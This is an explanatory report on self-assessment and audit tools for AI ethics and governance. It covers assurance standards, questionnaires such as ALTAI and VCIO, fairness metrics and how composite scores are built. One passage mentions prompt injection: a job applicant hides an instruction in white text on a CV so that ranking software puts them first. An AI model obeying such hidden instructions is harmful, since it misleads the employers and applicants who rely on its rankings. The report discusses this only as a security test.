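# Self-assessment and third-party audit tools for AI ethics and governance: how they are designed and what assurance they give

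## What the tools are and what assurance means

Self-assessment and audit tools for AI ethics and governance are instruments for judging how responsibly an organisation builds or uses artificial intelligence. Most consist of written questions or requirements and a method for turning the answers into a result, such as a list of gaps, a score, a level or a certificate. Companies use them to find weaknesses in their own practice. Some governments require their own departments to use them, and buyers ask suppliers for the results before signing a contract. The tools borrow heavily from accounting, product certification and information security, which use some terms differently, especially "audit" and "assurance".

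### Six kinds of tool

The simplest tool is the checklist. Mend.io, a security-software vendor, has one on its website called *Get your AI security readiness report*. It takes five minutes and has 25 questions, such as whether the firm has formally assigned responsibility for AI risk and whether it keeps an up-to-date inventory of its models and datasets. The respondent gets a list of gaps to close.

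An impact assessment examines the harm that one particular system could do. Canadian federal departments must complete one for automated decision systems, using the Government of Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool*. The questionnaire has 65 questions on risk and 41 on mitigation, covering matters such as the reversibility of the decision and the origin of the data. The total score determines which of four impact levels applies to the system. Higher scores bring heavier duties, including stricter peer review and more human involvement in decisions. The department fills in the form itself, once at the start of the design phase and again before the system goes into production, and publishes the final version.

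Maturity models rate an organisation's practice on a scale of ordered levels, from ad hoc to optimised. The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, released one for AI security in May 2026, with twelve categories and five levels. It assesses a firm's whole security programme. In *Introducing the AI Security Maturity Model (AISMM)*, Mogull (2026) stresses that it is neither a checklist of controls nor a measurement of any single AI project. The overall structure drew more than 600 public comments, but the control objectives, the items a firm checks itself against, had not yet gone through public review at release.

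Ethics is usually one heading among several in such models. OWASP, a non-profit foundation for software security, has a model with eight domains and three levels. Tripwire's *Understanding OWASP AI Maturity Assessment* lists "Responsible AI" beside data management, privacy and operations. MITRE, a non-profit that does research for the US government, has a model with six pillars, one of them for ethical, equitable and responsible use.

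A scored index combines many indicators (observable facts taken as signs that a requirement is met) into one number or grade. The SANS Institute's *Self-Assessment Tool* (2026), from a security-training company, turns 15 answers into a weighted stage, from "Unaware" to "Optimizing". Tools mix types freely. The SANS tool is also a maturity model because it assigns a stage, and Canada's questionnaire is both an index and an impact assessment. SANS tells users to cap at Stage 2 any capability that they cannot document, and users apply this cap themselves.

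In an audit, somebody examines the thing itself against stated criteria. In the best-known AI example, ProPublica, an American investigative newsroom, examined COMPAS, a program that estimates for US courts how likely a defendant is to reoffend. ProPublica reported bias against defendants of colour (Verma, Padh and Thelisson, 2025, *Can AI be Auditable?*).

A certificate is a written statement by a certification body that an organisation, product or system meets a standard, such as ISO/IEC 42001, the international standard for managing AI within an organisation. It is normally based on an audit.

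### Who assesses, and what

A hypothetical company sells software that reads job applications and ranks the candidates for interview. A large employer wants to buy the software, and its procurement office asks the vendor for proof of good AI governance. The office doesn't name a standard or say what would count as proof. The vendor could reply tomorrow with its stage from a 15-question form, or spend months obtaining a certificate.

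The possible replies differ first in who did the assessing. The usual terms come from *Conformity assessment* (2020), a glossary by ISO and IEC, the two main international standards organisations. An assessment is first-party if the vendor does it itself or hires an outside consultant who acts on its behalf and under its control, even if the report arrives on the consultancy's letterhead. It is second-party if the employer sends its own people or pays a firm to go in its place, because the assessor then has a user's interest in the product. ISO/IEC also puts regulators who protect consumers in this group. A third party is independent of the provider and has no user's interest in the product.

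In this glossary, independence means freedom from another's control or authority. It does not depend on who pays, and ISO/IEC warns against confusing the labels with the parties to a contract. So the vendor may pay for an assessment and still call it third-party. AI researchers sometimes use "third party" more loosely. *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* (Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues, 2026) defines it as anyone outside the team that designs, develops and deploys the system. Read literally, that would include a colleague from another department, whom ISO/IEC would count as first-party.

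The replies also differ in what the assessor looked at. An assessor could test the ranking model alone on sample CVs, or study the deployed system with the employer's own settings, recruiters and applicants. An assessor could also leave the software aside and examine how the vendor manages its work, including who signs off a new version and who handles complaints. Kim and colleagues use a similar distinction from the researcher Jakob Mökander, between "technology-oriented" audits of a system's properties and "process" audits of the provider's governance. They also repeat his criticism that there is little exchange between the two lines of research.

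| Type | Example | Assessor | Object |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checklist | Mend.io's 25 questions | First party | Management of AI security |
| Impact assessment | Canada's questionnaire | First party | One decision system |
| Maturity model | Cloud Security Alliance's model | First party | A whole security programme |
| Scored index | SANS's 15 questions | First party | Security practice |
| Audit | ProPublica on COMPAS | Third party | A deployed system |
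| Certificate | ISO/IEC 42001 | Third party | Management of AI |

Four of the six examples are first-party, and only two examine a particular system. An employer worried about unfair rankings would learn little about them from the four that don't, even if the results were good.

### The five elements of assurance

Accountants have the most developed account of what makes an organization's claims about itself reliable to outsiders. Their general rules for assurance on subjects other than past financial results are in *ISAE 3000 (Revised)* (2013), issued by the International Auditing and Assurance Standards Board (IAASB), which sets standards for the profession worldwide. Sustainability reports now have their own standard, but according to IAASB's *ISSA 5000 Sustainability Assurance Fact Sheet* (2025), ISAE 3000 remains in use for the other subjects. These include AI governance. The IAASB is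 only beginning to look at AI as a separate subject. Its *Latest On Our Projects*, updated in October 2026, lists "AI and cybersecurity assurance" among the matters proposed in June 2026 for a catalogue of technology questions.

An assurance engagement under ISAE 3000 has five elements. One is the involvement of three parties: a responsible party, who answers for what is being examined; a practitioner, who examines it; and intended users, who will read the result. The responsible party can be one of the users but cannot be the only one. *The five elements*, a guide from the English accountancy institute ICAEW, explains that the responsible party and the users can belong to the same organisation, with management as the responsible party and the board as the user.

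Assurance also requires an appropriate subject matter, meaning something identifiable that different people could measure consistently. The IAASB includes systems, processes and behaviour, with corporate governance as an example, so the vendor's management of its AI would qualify in principle.

Criteria are the harder condition to meet. They must be relevant, complete, reliable, neutral, understandable and available to the users. Criteria are reliable if different practitioners in similar circumstances would reach reasonably consistent results with them, and complete if they leave out nothing that could reasonably be expected to affect the users' decisions. The Board gives the example of customer satisfaction. One evaluator counts complaints resolved to the customer's acknowledged satisfaction, another counts repeat purchases within three months, and they reach different conclusions about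 the same shop. Vague descriptions of expectations do not count as criteria, and "good AI governance", the phrase the employer's procurement office used, is one such description. Nobody can give assurance on it until it is replaced with written requirements. Lowering the level of assurance does not help, because criteria too poor for a thorough engagement are also too poor for a light one.

The practitioner then needs enough evidence of good enough quality, and more evidence may not make up for poor quality. Finally, the practitioner writes a report with a clear conclusion. A practitioner may use a symbol, such as a seal on a website, only if the written report is readily available with it.

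Suppose the vendor sends the employer its stage from the SANS form. The subject matter is the vendor's security practice, and the user is the employer. The form's 15 questions on AI security are criteria of a sort, though they are hardly complete for someone deciding whom to trust with job applications. The practitioner is missing, because the vendor is both the responsible party and the examiner. The tested evidence is missing too, because nobody else has checked the vendor's files, however good they may be. The employer receives a stage, whereas an assurance report would give a conclusion signed by an independent practitioner.

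A self-assessment can still be the basis for assurance. In what accountants call an attestation engagement, someone other than the practitioner, often the responsible party, does the measuring. The practitioner then concludes whether the outcome is free of material misstatement, meaning errors large enough to influence the users' decisions. For example, the vendor could write "we are at Stage 4" and engage a practitioner to examine that claim. In a direct engagement, the practitioner does the measuring too.

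Hiring an expert to help fill in the form is a different service, which the IAASB classes as consulting. The practitioner and client agree the scope, and the work is generally for the client's benefit alone. Practitioners who report on such work should not misuse the words "assurance", "audit" or "review". This rule applies only to those who work under the IAASB's standards, and much of the AI governance industry does not.

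### Reasonable and limited assurance

Assurance can be reasonable or limited, and the wording of the conclusion shows which. Reasonable assurance is stronger, and its conclusion is stated positively. In one of the Board's model sentences, the practitioner's opinion is that "the entity has complied, in all material respects, with XYZ law". For limited assurance, the practitioner does less work and accepts a higher risk of being wrong. The practitioner states the conclusion negatively, reporting that in the work done "nothing has come to our attention" to suggest a material failure to comply.

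The value of a limited-assurance conclusion depends on how hard the practitioner looked. The Board says the work should raise users' confidence to a degree at least "clearly more than inconsequential", and the upper bound is just short of reasonable assurance. Because this range is very wide, a limited-assurance report ordinarily describes the work done at greater length than a reasonable-assurance report does, and an employer who receives one should read that description first. The Board also bars practitioners from switching to a limited-assurance conclusion because they cannot find enough evidence for a reasonable-assurance one.

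Reasonable assurance also falls short of certainty, because practitioners test samples, use judgement, and work with evidence that is mostly persuasive rather than conclusive. A conclusion about a process ordinarily covers only the period examined. If a practitioner confirms that the CV-screening vendor reviewed every new version of its model last year, that conclusion does not cover the version it ships next month.

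### The same words in AI research

Kim and colleagues, who also built and tried out a prototype assurance process, distinguish audit from assurance differently, treating an audit as one large component of assurance. In their usage, an audit examines a system's outcomes, mostly after deployment, and is more punitive, establishing what is wrong and which rules the system breaks. Assurance covers the process as well as the outcomes and continues throughout the system's life. It is often constructive, with the assessor working with the people responsible to reduce risks.

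Accountants also treat audits as a kind of assurance, but the rest fits badly with ISAE 3000. Under that standard, outcome and process differ only as subject matter, and continuous work with the client on improvements looks much like consulting. The IAASB lets practitioners add recommendations to a report if they are clearly separate from the conclusion. The worry behind this separation seems fair for AI too, since an assessor who helped design the vendor's complaints procedure will later have to judge it.

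Kim and colleagues acknowledge that other researchers use "audit" for what their own paper calls assurance. *Guidelines on Conducting Assurance Engagements*, from Uganda's accountancy institute (ICPAU), notes that people commonly apply "assurance" to any work that gives the recipient confidence. Verma and colleagues define an audit as independent, but later describe internal audits by an organisation's own staff. A document's title is therefore a poor guide to its contents, and it is safer to look for the practitioner, the criteria and the sentence that states the conclusion.

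### Two uses of a result

An organisation can use an assessment to improve its own practice or to convince somebody else, and the two uses conflict. NTIA's *Independent Evaluations* (2024), part of a US government agency's report on AI accountability, describes different benefits of self-assessments and independent evaluations. Insiders have better access to the relevant material, and internal methods were more mature than external ones at the time of the report, but organisations may judge themselves more leniently than an outsider would. Publishing the results does not solve this problem and may make it worse. BSA, a software industry group, told the agency that compulsory disclosure would lead firms to carry out less thorough assessments that find fewer problems. BSA's members have an obvious interest in that conclusion, though the mechanism is plausible. A compliance officer at the CV-screening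 vendor who answers "no" to nine of 25 questions helps the firm as long as the form stays internal, but once the sales team plans to forward it to the employer, every "no" makes the product harder to sell.

For the second use what counts is assurance value: how far a favourable result should raise a reader's belief that the claim behind it is true. Elementary probability gives this a form:

odds after the result = odds before × (chance of a good result if the claim is true ÷ chance of a good result if the claim is false)

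Suppose the employer starts by thinking there is a 50 per cent chance that the vendor governs its AI well. Suppose also that 95 of every 100 well-governed vendors would score well on a self-completed questionnaire, as would 80 of every 100 badly governed ones, since they can also tell which answers are wanted. The ratio is 95 to 80, about 1.2, so a good score should raise the employer's estimate to 54 per cent. If an outside assessor would pass the same 95 good vendors but only 20 of the bad ones, the ratio is 4.75, and a pass should raise the estimate to 83 per cent. The figures are invented, but the reasoning applies generally. Two equally favourable reports can differ greatly in worth, and in this example the difference comes entirely from how often a badly governed vendor would have received the same report.

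The ratio also applies to only one claim at a time. Proof that the vendor reviews each new version of its model may be strong evidence that it has a working review process, but weak evidence that the software ranks men and women equally well. The employer asked for "good governance" and has not yet worked out which of these claims it means to rely on.

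## How principles become questions

The employer in the earlier example wants CV-ranking software that is fair. Almost every set of AI ethics principles mentions fairness, and organisations had published well over a hundred such sets by 2020. But if the employer asks the vendor "Is your software fair?", the vendor will say yes, and the answer will be of little use. For a questionnaire to be useful, its writers must first decide what would count as fair and what facts would show it.

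### From a value to an answer scale

The AI Ethics Impact Group's *From Principles to Practice* (2020) sets out one of the clearest methods for turning principles into questions. VDE, a German engineering association, and the Bertelsmann Stiftung, a foundation, led the group. The method is called VCIO, after its four levels: values, criteria, indicators and observables. A value is a general ethical concern, such as justice. Criteria define when a system fulfils or violates the value. People usually can't observe directly whether a system meets a criterion, so they need indicators, which the group writes as questions. Observables are the possible answers, ranked from best to worst.

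The group works justice through all four levels. One path looks like this when applied to the CV-ranking software:

| Level | Content |
|---|---|
| Value | Justice |
| Criterion | The vendor detects and prevents biases |
| Indicator | Did the vendor run simulations before launch to identify possible biases? |
| Best observable | Yes, simulations designed for this specific use |
| Middle observable | Yes, but only general robustness simulations |
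| Worst observable | No |

To give the best answer, the vendor would have to simulate shortlists for the kinds of job the software will handle. A general robustness test might show that spelling mistakes in a CV barely affect the ranking, which is useful but has little to do with bias.

This is one of 18 indicators for justice, spread over five criteria. Others concern proxies (data such as a postcode that can stand in for ethnicity), the part that affected people play in the design, and the working conditions of those who label the training data. The group accepts that many people would leave that last item out of a definition of justice in AI. It says that nobody can deduce criteria from values, or indicators from criteria, and that each step needs a new value judgement. It gives the example of a lake whose water should be of good quality. People who drink the water want less phosphate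 in it than people who fish there do, so a level that is acceptable for fishing may be too high for drinking.

The group's answer scale contains a similar conflict over fairness in hiring. One indicator is whether the developer has analysed the training data for potential biases, and the best answer is that "demographic parity, equality of odds and opportunities are ensured". Demographic parity means that the software shortlists the same share of each demographic group. Equality of odds means that qualified applicants have the same chance of selection as each other whatever their group, and so do unqualified applicants. Equality of opportunity requires this only for qualified applicants.

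Suppose 100 people apply from each of two groups, with 50 qualified applicants in group A and 30 in group B. The software shortlists 80 per cent of the qualified and 10 per cent of the unqualified in both groups, so it satisfies equality of odds. It shortlists 40 + 5 = 45 people from group A and 24 + 7 = 31 from group B, so it fails demographic parity. In general, when the odds are equal,

difference in shortlisting rates = (rate for the qualified − rate for the unqualified) × difference in the share qualified

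The left side is zero only if both groups have the same share of qualified applicants or if the software cannot tell qualified people from unqualified ones. When the shares differ, no useful software can meet the standard for the best answer. The group behind the examples says they are work in progress and not detailed enough for direct use. Still, a vendor who ticked the box for the best answer on a finished form might be claiming something impossible.

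### The EU expert group's list

The best-known ethics questionnaire in Europe takes a less formal route. AI HLEG's *The Assessment List for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence (ALTAI)* (2020) came from a group of 52 experts that the European Commission had set up, and it followed a trial with more than 350 stakeholders. It has seven requirements:

- human agency and oversight
- technical robustness and safety
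- privacy and data governance
- transparency
- diversity, non-discrimination and fairness
- societal and environmental well-being
- accountability

*From P4 medicine to P5 medicine*, an article on AI in hospitals, counts 63 questions under these headings. Many come in pairs, the first about a risk and the second about a remedy. In ALTAI, for example, one question is whether users could over-rely on the system, and the next is whether the organisation has procedures to prevent this. For the CV vendor, the risk is that recruiters stop reading applications the software ranks low. Some questions offer a list of options, such as whether a person can intervene in every decision or only monitors the system's operation. A few ask for a plain fact, such as how long the provider will supply security updates.

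A web version also adds a score. Rajamäki, Gioulekas and colleagues (2023), in *ALTAI Tool for Assessing AI-Based Technologies*, used it on three pilot projects in health care for older people. Answers to the questions marked in blue feed a list of recommendations, and in those marked in red users judge their own compliance. At the end of each section, users rate themselves from 0 ("non-existing") to 4 ("fully adequate"). The tool then draws a diagram with one axis for each requirement and prints the recommendations.

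Radclyffe, Ribeiro and Wortham (2023), in *The assessment list for trustworthy artificial intelligence*, point out that users cannot see how much each question contributes to the scores in the diagram, or what the tool does with typed answers. The recommendations also do not always match the scores. Across the three health pilots, technical robustness and safety scored lowest, yet two of the three projects received no recommendation about it. Fairness received the most recommendations, 43 in all. *Augmented intelligence with voice assistance and automated machine learning in Industry 5.0* reports something similar for a factory system, which scored lower on human agency and on societal well-being but received no advice on either. This is probably because the recommendations come from specific answers, while the scores depend at least partly on how users rate themselves. Someone who sees only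 the diagram would therefore miss the recommendations, which are more specific.

AI HLEG tells organisations to assess the system's impact on fundamental rights before they start on the list, and the first suggested question is whether the system could discriminate on grounds such as sex or race. Radclyffe and colleagues note that skipping this assessment, or doing badly in it, has no significant effect on the ALTAI result. The CV vendor could therefore find a discrimination problem in this assessment and still get a respectable diagram.

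This is all consistent with what AI HLEG promised. It meant the list to prompt reflection inside an organisation. Users can pick the elements relevant to them, and the group doesn't guarantee that a system assessed with the list meets the seven requirements. Problems start when an organisation shows the diagram to outsiders.

### Asking about policies and asking about results

Most of ALTAI's questions are about process, asking whether the organisation did something or "put in place" something. The five main questions on accuracy cover matters such as data quality, monitoring and how the organisation communicates the expected accuracy to users, but none asks how accurate the system is. On fairness, ALTAI asks whether the organisation has metrics to test its chosen definition, but not what the tests found. A vendor with a thorough bias policy could truthfully answer yes to all these questions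 even if its product were biased.

An outcome question for the same vendor might be "Of the applicants whom recruiters judged qualified, what share did the software shortlist, by sex?" A vendor with a bad product would find this much harder to answer well. The vendor also needs data on applicants' sex and a trustworthy judgement of who was qualified, and the questionnaire's writer must define fairness and decide how large a gap between the sexes is tolerable. If the recruiters' judgements were biased, the software could score well by copying them.

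The AI Ethics Impact Group similarly argues that requirements on the system itself are easier to verify and make products comparable, while requirements on the process are better suited to disputed values and to the organisation around the software. But it warns that process requirements alone may invite "fig leaf behaviour", particularly from large companies with well-staffed compliance departments. The group therefore recommends using both, which seems right. Process questions are also the only kind available early in a project, when there are no results to report.

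Answers about process may depend little on the facts, because someone who understands the questions can write satisfactory answers for a company that doesn't exist. *Exploring the Assessment List for Trustworthy AI* (2021), for example, applied ALTAI to a driver-assistance system on behalf of an invented "Company X". Where the list called for a repeated review, the researchers wrote that Company X had set up a process for one, and they concluded that a compliant system was possible. This was a sensible way to test whether the questions suit the car industry. They mostly did, though the researchers wanted separate versions for different stages of development and for different industries.

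A yes-or-no answer doesn't show how much an organisation did. ALTAI asks whether the organisation attacked its own system to find weaknesses, and "yes" could mean one afternoon of testing or six months with an outside team. *From P4 medicine to P5 medicine* argues that closed answers are not enough for this reason, and that designers should justify choosing one safeguard over another.

Ordinal (ranked) answers can hold more information. One VCIO question is whether the operator has clarified responsibilities with the system's manufacturer, and the answers range from a clearly defined contract through some other written agreement and an oral agreement down to nothing. Apart from the oral agreement, each level describes something a reader could ask to see. ALTAI's self-rating is also ordinal, but its five levels are "non-existing", "completely inadequate", "almost adequate", "adequate" and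 "fully adequate". Two honest people could disagree about whether the same procedure is adequate or fully adequate. Yet AI HLEG's *The Assessment List for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence*, the web tool's introductory page, lists fewer "qualified adjectives that are open to interpretation" among the improvements after the trial.

The levels in a rating scale can be well described and still be ranked in a doubtful order. VCIO ranks reviewing responsibilities after significant changes above reviewing them at regular intervals. That order is probably right for a vendor that ships a new model every month, but an annual review might catch more at a vendor whose staff change more often than its software.

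### What "not applicable" does

Every general questionnaire contains questions that don't fit a given system, and forcing an answer to them produces odd results. *Trustworthy Data-driven Chronological Age Estimation from Panoramic Dental Images* (2026) describes AgeX, a system that helps dental experts estimate a person's age. AgeX received its lowest ALTAI score, 3.66, for human agency and oversight. The researchers commented that AgeX only assists the experts, who make the decisions. If they are right, the low score reflects poorly fitting questions more than a lack of oversight. But experts can rely too heavily on a tool that only assists them, and ALTAI includes a question about that risk.

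Letting respondents answer "not applicable" solves the problem of fit but reduces coverage, the share of questions that count towards the result. Suppose the CV vendor faces 60 questions and answers yes to 45, no to five and "not applicable" to ten. The same answers give a score of 90 per cent (45 out of 50) if the tool drops the ten, and 75 per cent (45 out of 60) if it keeps them in the total.

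It matters more which ten questions were left out than how many. If the vendor doesn't collect data on applicants' sex or ethnicity, it might mark every question about testing for bias as "not applicable". The accurate answer would be "unknown", because the questions do apply but the vendor has no means of answering them. The same problem arises with bought-in components. Kaye and Dixon (2023), in *Risky Analysis*, a report for the World Privacy Forum, a non-profit research group, note that firms cannot always see the inner workings of the third-party systems they use. A vendor that builds on another company's model may therefore be tempted to treat questions about training data as that company's responsibility.

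Branching questionnaires can skip questions without anyone marking them "not applicable". ALTAI's web version shows later questions based on earlier answers. This saves time, but a mistaken answer may remove a relevant question. For example, if someone wrongly answers "no" when asked whether users could over-rely on the system, the follow-up about safeguards may not appear. To know what a good result covers, a reader needs a list of the skipped questions and the reason each was skipped.

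### Security questions and ethics questions

Many tools, including ALTAI, cover both security and ethics in one form. The table lists some questions from ALTAI and VCIO alongside the records that an outsider could ask for.

| Question | Source | What an outsider could inspect | What would stay open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do you limit data access to qualified staff and log it? | ALTAI | Access list and logs | Whether the right people are on the list |
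| Did you attack the system to test it? | ALTAI | Test report | Attacks that nobody tried |
| Did you agree responsibilities with the manufacturer? | VCIO | Contract | Whether the supplier keeps to it |
| Did you consult affected communities about the definition of fairness? | ALTAI | Minutes and attendance lists | Whether anyone acted on the advice |
| Could the system harm society or democracy? | ALTAI | The organisation's own reasoning | Nearly everything |

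Security questions are generally easier to check because people agree on what counts as failure. If an applicant hides an instruction in white text on a CV and the software moves that applicant to the top, the software has failed, and a tester can repeat the test in front of the vendor. With fairness questions, the two sides may first have to argue about what fairness means. In the example of groups A and B, both parties could calculate correctly and still disagree, with one presenting the 45 and 31 shortlisted applicants as proof of bias and the other presenting the equal odds as proof of its absence.

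The wording of a question can matter as much as its subject, though. ALTAI asks whether the organisation "considered" data poisoning (corrupting the training data), model evasion (crafting inputs to get the classification an attacker wants) and model inversion (working out the model's parameters from outside). These are security questions, but an organisation can truthfully answer yes after a minute's thought in a meeting. The answer to an ethics question that asks for shortlisting rates by sex is far easier to verify.

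Some ethics questions become easier to check when the tool names the evidence it expects. *Ethical Considerations on Artificial Intelligence, Health and Health Care* suggests such evidence for applying ALTAI in medicine. For human oversight, it suggests looking for a control in the interface that lets a clinician overrule the system, a policy for escalating doubtful cases, and training materials. An assessor can find out in a few minutes whether the control exists, but its existence doesn't show that tired clinicians use it. These checks also require records, and Verma and colleagues report that AI developers often regard documentation as time-consuming and optional.

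### Borrowed questions and faulty measures

Most questionnaire writers draw on existing sources. A common one is the voluntary AI Risk Management Framework of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). *Clinical AI is Not (Yet) Trustworthy-But It Could Be* summarises the framework as covering the governance, mapping, measurement and management of risks throughout a system's life. The framework consists largely of short statements of what an organisation should have achieved, which are easy to turn into questions. For example, one statement calls for a mechanism to keep an inventory of AI systems. Adding "Do you have" to the front produces a question close to Mend.io's about an up-to-date inventory of models and datasets.

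Borrowing headings from a framework such as NIST's makes a questionnaire more credible and easier to compare with others. But NIST leaves each organisation to decide how to measure its risks and how much risk to accept, and a yes/no question omits both decisions. An organisation can answer yes to "Do you measure bias?" without saying how it measures bias or how much it accepts. NIST also warns, in a passage that Kaye and Dixon quote, that risk metrics "can be oversimplified, gamed, lack critical nuance".

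A questionnaire can end up quite far from its sources. *AI Governance Evaluator*, an entry in the OECD's catalogue of AI tools, describes a web questionnaire with criteria drawn from the OECD's principles, the EU's AI Act, Colombian regulations and the standard ISO/IEC 22989. Users need no technical expertise and receive a "compliance percentage". The OECD's principles are not binding, the AI Act is law, and ISO/IEC 22989 mainly defines terminology, so it is hard to say what 80 per cent compliance with the combination would mean.

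Tools also borrow measurement methods, and Kaye and Dixon found a more serious problem with these. They examined 18 governance tools from governments and international organisations in detail. Seven of them (usually quoted as 38 per cent) "mention, recommend, or incorporate" at least one of three methods that researchers have criticised.

One of these is the four-fifths rule, from US guidelines on hiring published in 1978. If one group's selection rate is below 80 per cent of the most successful group's rate, US agencies generally take this as evidence of adverse impact. In the earlier example, 31 divided by 45 is 69 per cent, so the CV software would fail, even though qualified applicants from both groups had the same chance of being picked. That result is a defensible reason to investigate, but the rule misses a lot as a measure of fairness because it ignores who was qualified. Suppose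 instead that each group has 50 qualified applicants, and the software picks 40 qualified and five unqualified people from group A, but 25 qualified and 15 unqualified people from group B. The ratio is 40 to 45, or 89 per cent, so the software passes even though it overlooks half of the qualified people in group B.

In 2023, the chair of the US agency that enforces employment discrimination law described the rule as "a check" used at the start of an investigation. Programmers have nevertheless built the rule's 80 per cent threshold into general fairness software, which people use outside hiring and outside the United States. Kaye and Dixon call this "off-label" use, by analogy with medicines.

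The two other methods, SHAP and LIME, estimate how much each input contributed to a model's output. For instance, they could indicate that a gap in employment lowered one applicant's ranking. Andrews writes in *Well-intentioned debiasing methods that hamper AI governance tools* that Kaye and Dixon object to both methods because they typically explain a single output and can mislead when people use them to explain a complex model as a whole.

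The figure of 38 per cent counts every tool that features the methods, even if it only mentions them. That is broader than Kaye's statement in the interview *How To Assess AI Governance Tools* (Hendrix, 2024) that 38 per cent of the tools "included faulty AI fixes", or Andrews's reference to "critical flaws". A framework from the US Government Accountability Office is among the seven because it names AI Fairness 360, a software package, as an example of guidance to consider. Only one of the package's several methods is at issue, an algorithm based on the 80 per cent threshold. Singapore's financial regulator is also on the list, although one of its documents cautions that SHAP and LIME may themselves introduce bias. The OECD's whole catalogue counts as one tool because 15 of its entries feature the methods. The case against AI Verify, a testing program from another Singaporean agency, is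 stronger because the program runs SHAP.

The review shows that official tools pass on contested methods, often under a brand name that hides them. Only one of the 18 tools named the four-fifths rule directly. These findings don't establish that 38 per cent of governance tools give wrong results. Users also can't count on the publisher to have checked a tool. Karine Perset of the OECD told Andrews that the organisation agreed with the concerns but could not vet every tool in its catalogue.

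Chile's public procurement agency has a more promising approach. Under its standard bidding terms for AI projects, the public body buying the system determines the fairness metrics and works with the vendor to refine them. The Chilean documents also mention LIME, so they are among the seven. But the same approach would help the employer in the example, who could specify the comparison it wants before any vendor chooses a flattering one.

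### What checklists change

There is little evidence that answering these carefully worded questions makes systems better. The partners in the three health pilots called ALTAI reliable and easy to use, but only one person represented each pilot in the study, whereas AI HLEG recommends a multidisciplinary team. Rajamäki and colleagues collected recommendations and opinions but did not measure whether the projects became safer or fairer afterwards.

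In 2020, Madaio and colleagues designed a fairness checklist together with people who build AI systems. They concluded that a checklist could turn ad hoc efforts into a regular process and give more influence to individual employees who were already pressing for fairness. They also thought its effect would depend on the organisation's culture. At the CV vendor, for example, an engineer who wants two more weeks for bias testing has a better argument if the release form requires a result, but only if managers are willing to delay a release when the result is missing. The study did not test whether the checklist made products fairer.

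The evidence on checklists is better in surgery, because researchers could count deaths. In 2009 Haynes and colleagues reported a large fall in deaths after hospitals introduced a surgical safety checklist. In 2014 Urbach and colleagues found no significant fall after hospitals across Ontario introduced one. Both studies compared patients before and after the change, so other developments in the same period could have affected either result. The results may differ because hospitals that join a study put more effort into using a checklist than hospitals across a whole province do. If so, the benefit came from the conversations and checks that the list prompted, and a completed form is weak evidence that those took place.

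An AI ethics checklist is probably less likely to work than a surgical one. A surgical team uses its checklist at the operating table, for one patient, and each task takes seconds, such as confirming the site of the incision. The CV vendor's staff may fill in theirs months before the software rejects its first applicant. A hospital also knows when a patient dies, but when the software ranks a qualified applicant 200th, the applicant will usually never learn of the mistake, and neither will the vendor unless somebody checks.

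## How answers become a score

The employer now has completed questionnaires from two vendors of CV-ranking software, the one in the earlier example and a rival. Each contains dozens of answers, and the procurement office wants one number per vendor. Statisticians call such numbers composite indicators and have long used them to rank countries. Their standard manual is the *Handbook on Constructing Composite Indicators* (2008), written by the OECD and the European Commission's Joint Research Centre. Its arithmetic and most of its warnings also apply to scoring companies.

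### From answers to comparable numbers

The designer of a scored tool first gives each possible answer a number. For example, the VCIO question on responsibilities agreed with the manufacturer has four answers: a clearly defined contract, a written agreement, an oral agreement, and nothing. The obvious coding is 3, 2, 1 and 0, which gives the step from nothing to an oral agreement the same value as the step from a written agreement to a clearly defined contract. A designer who thinks oral agreements are nearly worthless could use 10, 8, 1 and 0 instead. Both codings rank the answers in the same order, so the designer can only choose between them by opinion.

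Some indicators are already numbers, but in different units, such as the share of staff trained and the days taken to repair a security flaw. The designer has to put them on one scale. A common method is min-max rescaling:

rescaled value = 100 × (value − lowest value) ÷ (highest value − lowest value)

Suppose the vendor has trained 60 per cent of its staff. If the designer sets the ends of the scale at 0 and 100 per cent, the vendor scores 60. If the designer uses the lowest and highest figures among the companies examined so far, say 20 and 70 per cent, the vendor scores 80.

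Another method measures how many standard deviations a value lies above or below the average. A cruder one gives 1 to anything clearly above average, −1 to anything clearly below and 0 to the rest. Extreme values can't distort the result, but the OECD notes that critics object to losing information about absolute levels. For example, a country 25 per cent above the mean can receive the same mark as one 300 per cent above it.

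### Weights

The designer then decides how much each indicator counts. The OECD says that weights are "essentially value judgements", whichever technique produces them. Most composite indicators use equal weights, which look neutral but may hide a lack of evidence for choosing others. Weighting every question equally also gives more weight to subjects with more questions. If a form has 30 questions on security and ten on fairness, security counts three times as much as fairness.

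Closely related questions can have a similar effect, because the tool counts one strength twice. The usual response is to find indicators that rise and fall together and reduce their weights. But the OECD warns against doing this mechanically. In an index of firms' readiness for online business, the share of firms using the internet and the share with a website had a correlation of 0.88, yet one could still argue that they measured different things.

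Some designers openly choose unequal weights. Cisco's *AI Readiness Index Methodology* describes 49 indicators in six pillars, with each pillar weighted by its importance to overall readiness. One way to judge importance is to have experts divide a fixed number of points among the indicators, though the OECD recommends this for at most ten to twelve indicators because experts struggle with more.

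The choice of weighting method can change the results considerably. The OECD ranked 23 countries on technological achievement by applying five weighting methods to the same data. Finland came first under all five, though it tied once. Korea ranged from second to sixth, and Norway from fifth to sixteenth. A reader could therefore rely on Finland's position but not on Norway's, which depended mostly on the method.

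### Combining the areas

Suppose the employer's tool groups the answers into five areas, each on a scale from 0 to 100. The vendor scores 90 for human oversight, 80 for fairness, 80 for transparency, 20 for security and 80 for accountability. The rival scores 68 in every area. Let x₁ to xₙ be the scores and w₁ to wₙ the weights, which add up to 1. Three common ways to combine them are:

weighted arithmetic mean = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ

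weighted geometric mean = x₁^w₁ × x₂^w₂ × … × xₙ^wₙ

minimum rule = the lowest of x₁, x₂, …, xₙ

| Method | Vendor | Rival | Higher score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic mean, equal weights | 70 | 68 | Vendor |
| Arithmetic mean, security counted twice | 61.7 | 68 | Rival |
| Geometric mean, equal weights | 62.1 | 68 | Rival |
| Minimum | 20 | 68 | Rival |

The vendor wins under the arithmetic mean, the method most people would try first. The mean allows full compensation: strength in one area makes up for weakness in another at a constant rate. With equal weights, ten extra points for transparency cancel ten missing points for security. The weights therefore work as exchange rates between areas, although designers usually think of them as measures of importance. This compensation exists only in the score, since the vendor's 90 for human oversight does not help an applicant whose data leaks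 from its servers.

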